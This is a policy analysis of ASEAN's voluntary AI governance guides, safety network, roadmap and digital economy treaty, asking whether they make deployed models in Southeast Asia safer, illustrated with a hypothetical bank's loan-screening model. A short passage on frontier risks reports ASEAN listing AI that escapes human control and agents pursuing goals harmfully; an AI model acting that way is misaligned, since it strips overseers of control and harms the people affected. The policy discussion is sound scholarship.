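# ASEAN's voluntary approach to AI governance and its effect on the safety of deployed models

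## What ASEAN is, and what it takes for a rule to make deployed AI safer

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an organisation of eleven states that cooperate on trade, security and other matters, including the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2024 its digital ministers published a guide on AI governance and ethics, and in January 2025 they expanded it to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Both guides are voluntary for companies. *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither version has an enforcement mechanism or overrides national law. Some members, especially Vietnam, have begun to write binding AI laws of their own. The open questions are whether AI systems in use across Southeast Asia do less harm because of the regional guides, and whether the guides have led to any safety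 practice that an authority could require.

### An association of governments

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. According to ASEAN, Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste applied in 2011 and became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, which ASEAN marked in a statement, *Forging a New Era* (2025).

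The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) is the treaty that serves as ASEAN's basic law. ASEAN's highest body is the Summit, where the heads of state or government meet twice a year. Below it, ministers meet by subject. Article 2 commits members to "non-interference in the internal affairs of ASEAN Member States", and Article 20 bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice one determined government can block a proposal. Where consensus fails, the Summit may choose another way to decide, but it consists of the same governments. Serious breaches of the charter also go to the Summit, so a government in breach normally takes part in deciding its own case. For economic commitments, a formula called "ASEAN Minus X" lets some members go ahead while others wait, provided that all members agree to use it.

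Diplomats call this mixture of consensus and non-interference the "ASEAN Way", and it also shapes how staff at the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta behave. Joanne Lin, a former secretariat official, writes in Fulcrum's *Is the ASEAN Secretariat Overdue for a Renewed Mandate?* (2022) that staff present facts at meetings but keep their opinions to themselves. They do not criticise members or single them out in reports, so no written record shows which government objected to what. Lin traces this to the secretariat's beginnings, when governments were careful not to give bureaucrats the power to make decisions.

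ASEAN's members have kept its Secretariat small. Every member pays the same amount into the budget, so the total is in effect limited by what the poorest members can afford. Anoulak Kittikhoun and Lin, in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 6* (2025), put the annual operating budget at about $20 million and the staff at about 100 professional officers and 300 support staff. The staff service more than a thousand meetings a year, or about four every working day.

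ASEAN has no equivalent of the European Commission, which proposes laws that bind people and companies in every EU country and, in several fields, can investigate and fine companies. Under Article 11 of its charter, ASEAN's Secretary-General is to "facilitate and monitor" the implementation of agreements and report to the Summit. The charter's procedures are for disputes between member states, and Article 5 leaves each member to pass whatever domestic legislation its obligations require. If an AI company harms people in Southeast Asia, the secretariat cannot demand documents from it, so any investigation would be up to a national authority, if one has the power to act.

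### Why the bloc often prefers guides

ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary by choice, since ASEAN can make treaties when its members want them. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of binding AI rules for the region, gives the example of the 2002 agreement on transboundary haze, the smoke from land and forest fires that drifts across borders. More recently, the governments signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reported that it is due to enter into force 180 days after signing.

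*From Paper to Practice* (Fong 2024), a study of ASEAN's first AI guide written for Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, gives three reasons for the voluntary approach. ASEAN has no central legislature, its members differ widely in digital and regulatory capacity, and the guide's sponsors stressed business innovation over other aims at its release. In the World Bank's 2021 percentile ranking of regulatory quality, Fong found that ASEAN's high-income members averaged 90.9 and its upper-middle-income members 63.9, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam all fell below 50. A common AI law strict enough to add much in Singapore would exceed the capacity of regulators in several other member states.

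Some scholars do not see ASEAN's preference for guides as a weakness. In *Soft law in hard times*, a paper on ASEAN trade policy, Song calls the reliance on non-binding instruments a deliberate strategy, in which treaties set the obligations and non-binding texts guide how members carry them out. Kittikhoun and Lin accept much of the criticism but think that the usual remedies, such as majority voting or suspending members who misbehave, would do more harm than good in so diverse a group. They add that ASEAN moves faster on practical subjects than on strategic ones, and cite its joint procurement of COVID-19 vaccines. AI safety could be one of the practical subjects, at least where the problem is fraud or a faulty product rather than rivalry between the United States and China.

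By contrast, in *Soft but Ethical*, a 2025 paper listed by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Benjamin Ang accept that the approach is flexible but count the lack of enforceable safeguards among its problems. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* takes a middle position, suggesting that the voluntary approach might be a stopgap while governments build capacity, but that members could meanwhile drift apart towards European, American or Chinese models of regulation.

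### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law means written norms, such as guides and declarations, that create no legal duty and carry no legal penalty. NBR (2025), a brief from the National Bureau of Asian Research, lists its usual forms in Southeast Asian AI policy: ethical guidelines, governance frameworks, national roadmaps and readiness assessments. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce by order, penalty or loss of licence.

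A document's title does not always show whether it is binding or voluntary. What happens to someone who ignores it is a more reliable guide. A central bank may publish "guidelines" on the use of computer models and then question the licence of a bank that neglects them, which makes them close to a binding rule for that bank. A statute that no regulator enforces may have less effect than those guidelines.

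Soft law can also shape binding law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that one use of soft law is to supply vocabulary that domestic law later adopts. It gives the example of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose non-binding definition of an AI system was taken up in the EU's AI Act. The ASEAN guides could work in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes the expanded guide as non-binding guidance and describes its purpose as greater policy alignment among the members. A guide with that purpose has most of its effect, if any, through the rules that governments later write.

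### Who builds the model and who uses it

AI rules usually distinguish the developer, which designs or produces an AI system, from the deployer, which puts it to use, though one company can be both. In Southeast Asia the two are often in different countries, because the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, write that a state without a leading developer must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that such models become de facto standards that other countries must use, although the training data often underrepresent those countries.

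The distinction matters because developers and deployers control different things. To take an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. The deployer chooses the task, decides whether a person checks the output, and receives complaints. In Fong's account, developers answer to deployers, and deployers answer to end users.

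Suppose a bank with branches in Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand buys access to a language model from the Californian company that built it. The bank is the deployer and the Californian company is the developer. The bank uses the model to screen loan applications. The model reads each application in the applicant's language, summarises it, and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look by a loan officer. The danger is that the model recommends refusing people who would have repaid, perhaps because it handles Thai or Vietnamese less well than English, and that neither they nor the bank ever notice.

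Most existing rules would apply to the bank before they applied to the model's developer in California. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions that bear on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Where duties applied, they fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already under supervision. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument the study discusses, thinks that states in this position should still concentrate on deployment, since they are unlikely to be able to constrain the leading laboratories.

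### From a regional text to a model's behaviour

For an ASEAN guide to make the bank's loan screening safer, something like the following has to happen.

1. Regional text: ASEAN's members agree on a document that recommends a definite safety step.
2. National rule or supervision: a government writes the step into law, or a supervisor starts to expect it.
3. Company practice: the developer or the deployer takes the step.
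4. Behaviour in use: the model causes harm less often, or people find and stop the harm sooner.

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. If each of the last three stages had a 50% chance of following the one before it, a recommendation in a guide would change a model's behaviour one time in eight. The real odds are unknown. Fong notes that the 2024 guide addresses organisations more than governments, so a company could also skip a stage by adopting a recommendation without a national rule.

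The regional text takes the least evidence to assess, since anyone can read it. Its recommendations need to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has followed them. "Test the model in every language your customers use" meets that standard, unlike "be fair".

Influence on national rules is harder to establish, because an Indonesian or Thai text that resembles the ASEAN guide may simply share its sources. Fong records that the guide's drafters drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines. Better evidence would be wording borrowed from the guide, dates showing that the national text came later, or officials acknowledging that they used the guide. Finding it requires consulting the national laws and comparative legal studies. This stage deserves close attention because, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance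 of Artificial Intelligence*, states still decide whether and how soft commitments take effect, despite the talk of many stakeholders.

Assessing whether a rule changed company practice requires records of what firms did, such as audits, published test results and filings with regulators. Ideally, these would come from before and after the rule was introduced, or from both firms it covers and firms it doesn't. A page of principles on a company's website is weak evidence. Fong judged in 2024 that even implementing the region's national guidelines, "not to mention the enforcement", remained a key challenge.

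A company can comply on paper without changing its model, so the model's behaviour needs separate evidence. Schwab and colleagues discuss Christoph's argument that AI compliance is divisible, meaning a developer can sell the identical model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. They also cite Iradukunda's opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models operate on the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If Christoph is right, a Southeast Asian rule could produce more documentation without changing a model's loan decisions. The relevant evidence is tests of models in Southeast Asian languages and the record of incidents and official action against AI services.

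Even a clear improvement would leave the cause in doubt. The Californian developer might have improved its model's Vietnamese for commercial reasons, or to satisfy regulators in Brussels. Looking at binding regimes elsewhere helps a little, because they give some idea of how much a rule with penalties can achieve.

### When a safety practice is enforceable

One outcome to look for is deployed model safety, meaning how rarely a model in real use causes harm and how quickly people find and stop that harm. Another is enforceable safety practice. Either can occur without the other. The bank might test its model in Thai every month out of caution, which would protect borrowers but give authorities nothing to enforce. It might also file a form that the law requires and change nothing else.

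A safety practice is enforceable when it meets four conditions:

- Duty: the law obliges an identifiable party to take the step.
- Authority: a public body has legal power over that party.
- Detection: the body has some means of learning that the party has not taken the step, such as inspections, compulsory reports or complaints.
- Consequence: the body can respond with an order, a penalty or the loss of a licence.

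A law might require lenders to test their models in their borrowers' languages. If it names no regulator, a careless lender has little to fear. If it names one but requires no records of the tests, the regulator will probably learn of a missing test only after borrowers complain, and people wrongly refused a loan by a model seldom know they have grounds to complain.

Real regimes often fall short at one of these points. In the sample studied by Schwab and colleagues, almost every body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on what it found. Prohibitions in the sample addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so, in their reading, enforcement comes only after harm has occurred. Enforcement is also harder across borders. A regulator in Hanoi or Jakarta can summon the managers of a local bank branch, but it may be unable to enforce a legal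 duty against a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country.

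## What the two ASEAN guides ask for

ASEAN's 2024 guide mostly advises organisations that build or use AI, while its 2025 guide mostly advises ASEAN's own policymakers on generative AI. The guides set out what ASEAN wants done and by whom, but they don't show whether anyone has done it.

### The 2024 guide's principles and tasks

The 2024 guide is limited to "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mainly classify, filter, recommend or predict. It covers commercial uses and excludes military ones. It is unclear whether it covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, because the scope reads "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications".

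The loan-screening model is generative because it is a language model, but it also predicts whether a consumer is creditworthy, which the guide mentions as a use of AI in decision-making. The bank can use the guide however the model is classified, because in 2025 ASEAN extended the earlier definitions and recommendations to generative AI, except where the newer text specifies otherwise.

The 2024 guide has seven principles, each with some practical advice:

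- Transparency and explainability: tell people when AI is involved in a decision, and explain simply how it reaches its results.
- Fairness and equity: test regularly for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety: assess risks and test before use, let people step in to prevent harm, and protect the system from attack.
- Human-centricity: design for people's benefit, and avoid "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.
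- Privacy and data governance: obey data protection law and collect no more data than necessary.
- Accountability and integrity: make named people responsible, and record and correct errors.
- Robustness and reliability: check that the system copes with unexpected input and gives consistent results.

Four components turn the principles into company routines. The first is internal governance, such as an AI ethics board to which staff refer the riskier systems. ASEAN accepts that a board may be too much for a small company, which can concentrate on the risks themselves. The second is deciding how much people should supervise the system. The third is operations management, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. ASEAN asks companies to check that the training data represent the people the system will serve and include enough material in the relevant languages, to test for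 fairness before launch, and to watch for declining accuracy as conditions change.

The last component is communication with customers and others. ASEAN suggests channels for complaints and calls it "reasonable" to offer human review when a fully automated decision could affect someone significantly. One of its sample explanations, which would suit a lender, is "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

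Most of this advice assumes that the deployer knows how its system works, but a bank that buys a model from California may not. ASEAN recommends a contract that requires the seller to supply information. It also recommends asking for a model card, a short document on the model's intended use, testing and limits. If the information is unavailable, the bank should judge how much the gap matters and whether to use the product at all. This is sensible, although a regional bank may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms.

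### The risk grid

To decide how closely people should supervise a system, a company estimates the severity and the probability of harm. Each can be low or high, which gives four combinations. ASEAN describes three risk levels separately, in words. Putting those levels into the grid gives this result:

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity of harm | High risk | High risk |
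| Low severity of harm | Minimal risk | High risk |

ASEAN defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, which leaves nothing to count as medium risk. Read literally, this means that an online shop whose recommendations often annoy people but never seriously harm them would need close human control. Yet ASEAN also uses product recommendation as its example of AI that can run without human approval. ASEAN may have meant cases where only severity or only probability is high to be medium risk, but the text does not say so.

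There are three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and people cannot override it.

ASEAN recommends a human in the loop where the severity and probability of harm are both high. It also warns of automation bias, in which reviewers become so used to a system being right that they approve its mistakes. It offers no measure of the problem, such as how often the bank's loan officers overrule the model.

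Suppose the bank screens 10,000 applications a month and the model wrongly recommends refusing 1% of them. The probability of harm to any one applicant is 1%, which looks low, but the model makes about 100 wrong recommendations a month, so harm to at least one applicant is practically certain. ASEAN tells companies to consider how many people a system could affect, but it doesn't tell them which of these probabilities to use in the grid.

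Severity is just as open to interpretation. A family refused a loan may lose its shop, or may only have to apply to another bank. ASEAN lists both the effect on livelihoods and the reversibility of harm as factors. Two risk officers could therefore cite the guide for different decisions. One could reasonably rate both severity and probability high, so that a loan officer decides every case. The other could rate both low, tell applicants about the AI, and let the model refuse people by itself.

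The average error rate can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 applications are in English or Indonesian, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 2,000 are in Thai or Vietnamese, with a rate of 3%. That makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second, or 1% overall. Someone applying in Thai is six times as likely to face an error as someone applying in English, but the grid has room for only one estimate. ASEAN does encourage companies to consider vulnerable and marginalised groups, so a careful bank might fill in a grid for each language.

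### Annex A, the risk assessment form

The bank would record its reasoning in Annex A, a template that ASEAN adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. It has 39 questions on the system's purpose, internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication. Operations take up 23 of them, and many of those concern data. Beside most questions are suggestions, usually starting with "Consider", and an empty box for the response. Some of the bank's entries might look like this:

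| Question, in shortened form | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| 3.1 How probable and severe is the harm? | Low probability for each applicant, high severity for those wrongly refused. |
| 3.2 How far should people be involved? | Human in the loop. A loan officer decides every application. |
| 4.13 Do the data represent the conditions of use? | Unknown. The developer does not disclose how much Thai or Vietnamese text it used. |
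| 4.15 Will there be tests on different demographic groups? | Yes, by sex and age. |
| 4.17 Can the bank explain a particular prediction? | Partly. The model gives reasons, but we cannot confirm that they are the real ones. |
| 4.22 Will an independent team try to reproduce the results? | No. |
| 5.3 Can users opt out? | On request. A loan officer then reads the application without the model. |

Annex A has no pass mark, so answers of "unknown" and "no" would not oblige the bank to delay the launch. The bank may also decide that a question is irrelevant to its business. Although the guide gives advice on language data elsewhere, none of the 39 questions is specifically about how well the system works in each language, so the bank could complete the form conscientiously and still miss the fault most likely to harm its Thai customers.

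ASEAN intends the form for developers, deployers and their ethics committees, and does not ask them to send it to the ASEAN Secretariat or a national authority. It recommends keeping the completed form for audits and for answering challenges from customers and others. If a bank has no ethics committee and no auditor asks for the form, the employee who filled it in may be the only person who reads it. A banking supervisor might demand a copy under national law, but a borrower would probably never see one.

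### Examples and requests to governments

The 2024 guide includes six organisations as examples, three of them from Singapore. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, predicts hospital bills with 82% accuracy, and medical advisers check its models' results. Singapore's education ministry monitors a system that recommends learning materials. The country's Smart Nation Group requires approval before government teams try language models on outside users, although the guide is about traditional AI. The Indonesian platform Gojek tests its models on a fixed dataset before launch. At Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, a management committee vets AI decisions, and the consultancy EY sorts its models into three risk tiers.

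These accounts read like company profiles, and none describes a failed test, a harmed customer or a withdrawn system. They are also poor evidence of the guide's influence, since the organisations adopted the practices before ASEAN published it.

The guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups and innovation, fund research, promote tools for AI governance, and teach the public about AI's risks and benefits. For the region, it recommends setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the guide to generative AI, and compiling examples. ASEAN does not recommend that governments pass an AI law or give a regulator the power to inspect AI systems, so a government could follow all five national recommendations without changing the bank's legal position.

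### The 2025 guide on generative AI

The expanded guide starts from six risks already named in the 2024 guide: mistakes that sound convincing, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, intellectual property infringement, loss of privacy, and embedded bias. In the introduction, ASEAN gives companies general advice, such as testing for bias and adding guardrails, which are technical limits on what a system will do. The policy recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level and expressly exclude national policymakers, although ASEAN recommends in the conclusion that member states apply the guide voluntarily. The recommendations cover nine policy areas, each with a list of "areas for ASEAN to explore".

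Six of these areas concern the conditions for using AI well:

- Accountability: hold forums on how developers, cloud companies, deployers and users should share responsibility.
- Data: collect open datasets in the region's languages and coordinate data protection.
- Trusted development and deployment: write safety guidelines and agree what developers should disclose, as on a food label.
- Security: share ways of finding vulnerabilities and write guidelines for secure design.
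- Content provenance: share methods, such as watermarks, for showing where content came from.
- AI for public good: publish good examples and educate the public.

Incident reporting, testing and safety research bear more directly on harm from models in use. ASEAN discusses reporting incidents within a company and to regulators, customers and other outsiders. It wants the burden of reporting to depend on severity, and notes that existing rules on data and cybersecurity breaches may already apply. It proposes a common understanding of how to define, track, document and report incidents, drawing on work by the OECD, but no deadline, compulsory reports or regional register. If the bank found that its model had misread 60 Vietnamese applications, it could not learn from the guide whom to notify.

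ASEAN favours outside testers because they are more impartial, but notes that reliable testing methods are still being developed and that there must be enough independent organisations to use them. It suggests an agreed list of preferred testing tools, and gives Singapore's Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models, as an example. It also suggests regional benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The two test sets it names for measuring bias and toxic language, BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, are in English, so neither would reveal a weakness in Thai.

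ASEAN's proposed role in safety research is to help researchers share results and set priorities, and to connect national AI safety institutes where these exist. The section contains no budget or research programme, so the proposal would do more for members that already fund safety research than for those that have none to share.

The expanded guide's own four examples are Project Moonshot, a language model built for Vietnamese, another built for Thai, and the internal AI programme of the consultancy Accenture. ASEAN also consulted Accenture's experts on the guide and cited the firm's forecast of economic gains from generative AI. The advice may still be good, but because of these ties the Accenture example is not an independent assessment.

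### Frontier risks and AI agents

ASEAN discusses the most serious dangers under the heading "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". They include AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, and AI agents that pursue their goals in ways that harm people. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, often by operating other software. ASEAN described harmful autonomous agents as a risk for "the longer term" and reported a "broad consensus" that the technology of the time could not become independent of human control.

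That judgement was about the models of 2024, and agents have since entered ordinary commercial use. In their January 2026 statement, ASEAN's digital ministers still described the working group's activities as building on the two guides and announced no revision of either (ASEAN, 2026).

An agent can expose gaps in the guides even when it stays under human control. Suppose the bank upgrades its model to request missing documents from applicants and close inactive files. A loan officer still decides every refusal, so the bank records that a human is in the loop. The agent asks a Thai applicant for the wrong document, receives no reply and closes the file. Closing a file does not count as a refusal, so no officer reviews the application.

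In the 2024 guide's prompts for the planning stage, ASEAN asks which actions the "AI agent" will perform autonomously, which is a good question for this case. A bank that answered it for each action might require approval before the agent closes a file. But the question does not appear in Annex A, and the three degrees of human involvement describe whole systems instead of single actions. ASEAN's advice to record system behaviour would help the bank trace the mistake later. Neither guide discusses limits on the tools and accounts that an agent may use.

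### What a regulator would have to add

Neither guide creates a duty, an authority or a penalty, so none of their recommendations is enforceable as it stands. The recommendations differ in how easily an outsider could tell that someone had ignored them, and in how much work a regulator would need to make them binding.

| Request | Addressed to | Could an outsider check it? | What a binding version would need, besides a regulator and a penalty |
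|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about the use of AI | Deployers | Yes, from forms and websites | A duty to disclose |
| Test for bias and correct it | Deployers | Partly, since there is no set measure or pass mark | A test method, a frequency and filed results |
| Keep a human in the loop for the riskiest systems | Deployers | Hardly, since each company rates its own risk | A legal list of high-risk uses |
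| Complete and keep Annex A | Developers and deployers | Only if the company shares it | A duty to file it or produce it on request |
| Offer human review of serious automated decisions | Deployers | Yes, a customer can ask for one | A right to review and a deadline |
| Obtain information about a model by contract | Deployers | Only with access to the contract | A duty on the developer to supply it |
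| Train workers, fund research, inform the public | National governments | Yes, from budgets and programmes | A treaty commitment, since these are tasks for states |
| Agree what an AI incident is | ASEAN | Yes, once ASEAN publishes a definition | A duty on companies to report incidents |
| Develop regional benchmarks | ASEAN | Yes, once ASEAN publishes them | A duty to run the tests and a minimum score |
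| Share safety research | ASEAN | Partly, from meetings and publications | Probably funding more than law |

Disclosure of AI use is the easiest request to check, but it would do little about the model's errors. A woman in Hanoi may learn from a form that AI will process her application, but not that it misread her income. Testing the model in Vietnamese could catch the error, but a regulator would first have to decide what counts as an adequate test.

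### Flexibility and its critics

Fong approves of ASEAN's light touch but warns that it could be ineffective. One of her main criticisms is that the 2024 guide concentrates on preventing harm and gives too little attention to redress afterwards. She recommends updating existing laws, such as those on copyright and electronic commerce, which would be quicker than drafting new ones. The bank's customers face this gap in redress because ASEAN advises the bank to hear their complaints but gives them no claim to compensation.

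Fong also doubts that every company could afford to follow the guide. Compliance costs more per employee in small firms, and specialists are scarce. She cites an industry estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short 2.7 million cybersecurity workers in 2023. She proposes introducing safeguards in stages according to risk, perhaps starting with finance and health care, and helping small firms with grants or tax relief. Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* goes further in one respect, calling for "targeted, binding measures" alongside voluntary guidelines.

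Defenders of the guides stress how much ASEAN's members differ. Huang and Lee call the guides a starting point that suits the region better than copying the EU, China or the United States, and expect each government to adapt them. Eunice Huang leads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific, though the article gives her and Lee's personal views. Fong similarly argues that detailed rules from above might not fit firms of different sizes and capacities. ASEAN's ministers showed the same preference in January 2026, when they noted recommendations from a separate project with industry. ASEAN described them as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which members could choose.

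The claim that the guides fit the region is only partly convincing. Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* found that the 2024 guide has the same core components as Singapore's 2020 framework. Differences between governments also do not always match those between companies. Fong reports a 2023 survey by the technology firm Cisco in which 71% of respondents in Indonesia and 69% in Vietnam rated their organisations fully or moderately prepared for AI, against 48% in Singapore. The survey covered only organisations with at least 500 employees, and these self-ratings may reflect confidence more than ability. Still, they are a reason not to assume that companies in countries with weaker regulators are unable to follow more exact advice.

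The defence is strongest as a case for keeping the guides voluntary, since regulators' capacity varies so much. But differences between members do not explain why the risk grid has no place for medium risk, or why Annex A omits performance in each language. ASEAN could fix both without making anything compulsory. For example, it could advise lenders to test a model on the same 500 past applications in every language they accept, and to publish the error rates.

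More exact wording would also help governments borrowing from the guides. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* predicted that the 2024 guide's effectiveness would depend on how closely members referred to it in their national strategies. A Thai or Indonesian official could copy a language test into a rule for banks almost word for word, but would have to do most of the drafting if the guide said only "Test regularly for bias".

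## ASEAN's working group, safety network and digital economy treaty

Besides the guides, ASEAN has a working group on AI, a roadmap to 2030, a safety network and a digital economy treaty. Only the treaty is legally binding, and its parties are governments. As ASEAN describes them, none of the four gives a regional body power over companies, so they would affect the bank and its Californian supplier only through national law or if the companies chose to cooperate.

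### The Working Group on AI Governance

ASEAN set up the Working Group on AI Governance after recommending it in the 2024 guide. The group supports a regular meeting of senior digital officials, which coordinates and advises on AI for ASEAN as a whole. According to the digital ministers' January 2026 statement, the group is also ASEAN's point of contact on AI for foreign governments and industry, and it runs training and discussions with companies.

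At the same meeting the ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which puts the working group in charge of harmonising AI policy and strengthening "collective safety efforts". The tasks it lists are sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The bank could use a sandbox to run its loan-screening model on real applications while officers made every decision without seeing the model's advice. But a banking supervisor would have to run the sandbox, because the working group cannot license banks or exempt them from any rule.

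### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap* (ASEAN, 2025) lists actions for governments to take from 2025 to 2030. The US aid agency USAID paid for it, and the contractor DAI and the consultancy Access Partnership did much of the work. Some actions are for the region as a whole, and others are for individual governments, depending on how ready they are. For example, a country in the lowest tier should write a national AI strategy and enforce data protection better, while one in the middle tier should open a national sandbox.

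ASEAN chose eight priorities, including training civil servants, supporting start-ups, building data centres and networks, and holding more dialogue on AI governance. Testing models and reporting incidents are not among them, though risk monitoring appears later, in the actions for individual governments.

Governments find their tier by scoring themselves on 40 questions, in four groups of ten, with up to three points for each question. A country that scores at least 21 out of 30 in a group is in the "advanced" tier for that group. One question is whether the country has any tool or organisation to monitor whether AI companies carry out responsible AI measures. A government with neither would lose three points, but could still score 27 and be in the advanced tier. In another group, a country could lose points for protecting its citizens' data, because one question is about privacy laws that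 contradict efforts to promote AI.

The Roadmap contains no scores for actual countries, since the aim was not to rank them. Its timetable is "not meant to be seen as an obligation nor a constraint", and ASEAN does not plan to assess the programme's effectiveness until 2029. A government that ignored the Roadmap would face no penalty and, until then, would probably not be compared unfavourably with its neighbours.

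### The safety network

ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The network was a Malaysian project. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a statement from a Malaysian government agency, describes a feasibility study and consultations carried out after the digital ministers approved the idea in January 2025. The network is meant to support the senior digital officials and the working group by building members' skills, promoting safety research and encouraging organisations to adopt safe practices.

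CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups, describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. The network's listed functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research and support the development of safeguards. They do not include inspecting companies or ordering them to withdraw a model. ASEAN's leaders left the network's operating rules and funding to ministers, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal.

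The launch of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the initial rollout would come by early 2026. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that a headquarters in Malaysia was still expected early in the new year, once the digital ministers approved Malaysia's proposal. It would have its own secretariat and a governing council of senior officials.

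The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the ministers, meeting in January 2026, had endorsed the declaration their leaders had already adopted, and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. In their joint statement, the ministers committed to "operationalise the Network" but mentioned no budget, staff or opening date. Six months later, on 18 July, ASEAN's Secretary-General said in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

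As of early December 2026, there were no known staff figures, budget, test results or publications from ASEAN AI Safe, and no known announcement of its formal launch. It had probably not begun regular work, though a small team in Kuala Lumpur may have been preparing for it. More than a year after the declaration, there was no sign that the network had made any deployed model safer. New international bodies often start slowly, and this one needs eleven governments to agree on who pays.

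### A treaty that binds governments

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, or DEFA, has much more legal weight. Negotiations began in September 2023. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reported that they ended at a meeting of economic officials in Manila in late May 2026. Ministers signed the agreement there on 14 November. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce and sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

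The digital economy treaty is due to enter into force on 13 May 2027. Some members must also complete domestic procedures. In March 2026 BusinessWorld quoted a Philippine official as saying that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. A member that has not completed its procedures by 13 May 2027 may be bound later than the others, depending on the treaty's final clauses.

Members that are ready for a particular initiative can start before the others, much as under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda and other reporters that this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. He gave the example of a group of countries allowing data to cross their borders in certain sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

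The first projects are likely to concern digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. AI safety was not among the priorities Gan named. The rules on data could affect the bank sooner than anything on AI. If it became easier to send loan applications from Bangkok or Jakarta to Singapore, the bank could run one model for the whole region at lower cost. Any weakness in the model's Thai would then spread as the bank used it more widely, unless the supervisors involved tested for it.

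### How much DEFA demands on AI

A binding treaty can contain clauses that demand very little. Much depends on the verb, as some possible clauses on AI show:

| Possible wording | What a government would owe | When it would be in breach |
|---|---|---|
| "shall require lenders to test AI systems" | A national rule on testing | If it made no such rule |
| "shall endeavour to promote AI testing" | A genuine attempt | If it made no attempt, which is hard to prove |
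| "shall cooperate on AI testing" | Some participation in joint work | If it refused to take part at all |
| "recognise the importance of AI testing" | Nothing definite | Practically never |

Earlier agreements mostly use the weaker forms. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, governments "shall endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for AI. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), a lobby group for European companies, named that agreement as one of the models for its proposed DEFA wording.

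Before the signing, JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, expected DEFA's work on AI to be capacity building, without enforceable standards, because most members had no AI regulation of their own. Official descriptions of the finished agreement fit that expectation. ASEAN's (2026) statement on the end of the negotiations lists AI as one of the "emerging technologies" in a long series of subjects. Seven weeks after the talks ended, Kao spoke in Shanghai of "cooperation in emerging technologies, with particular focus on AI in DEFA". Ministers would probably have announced any agreement to regulate developers or require tests.

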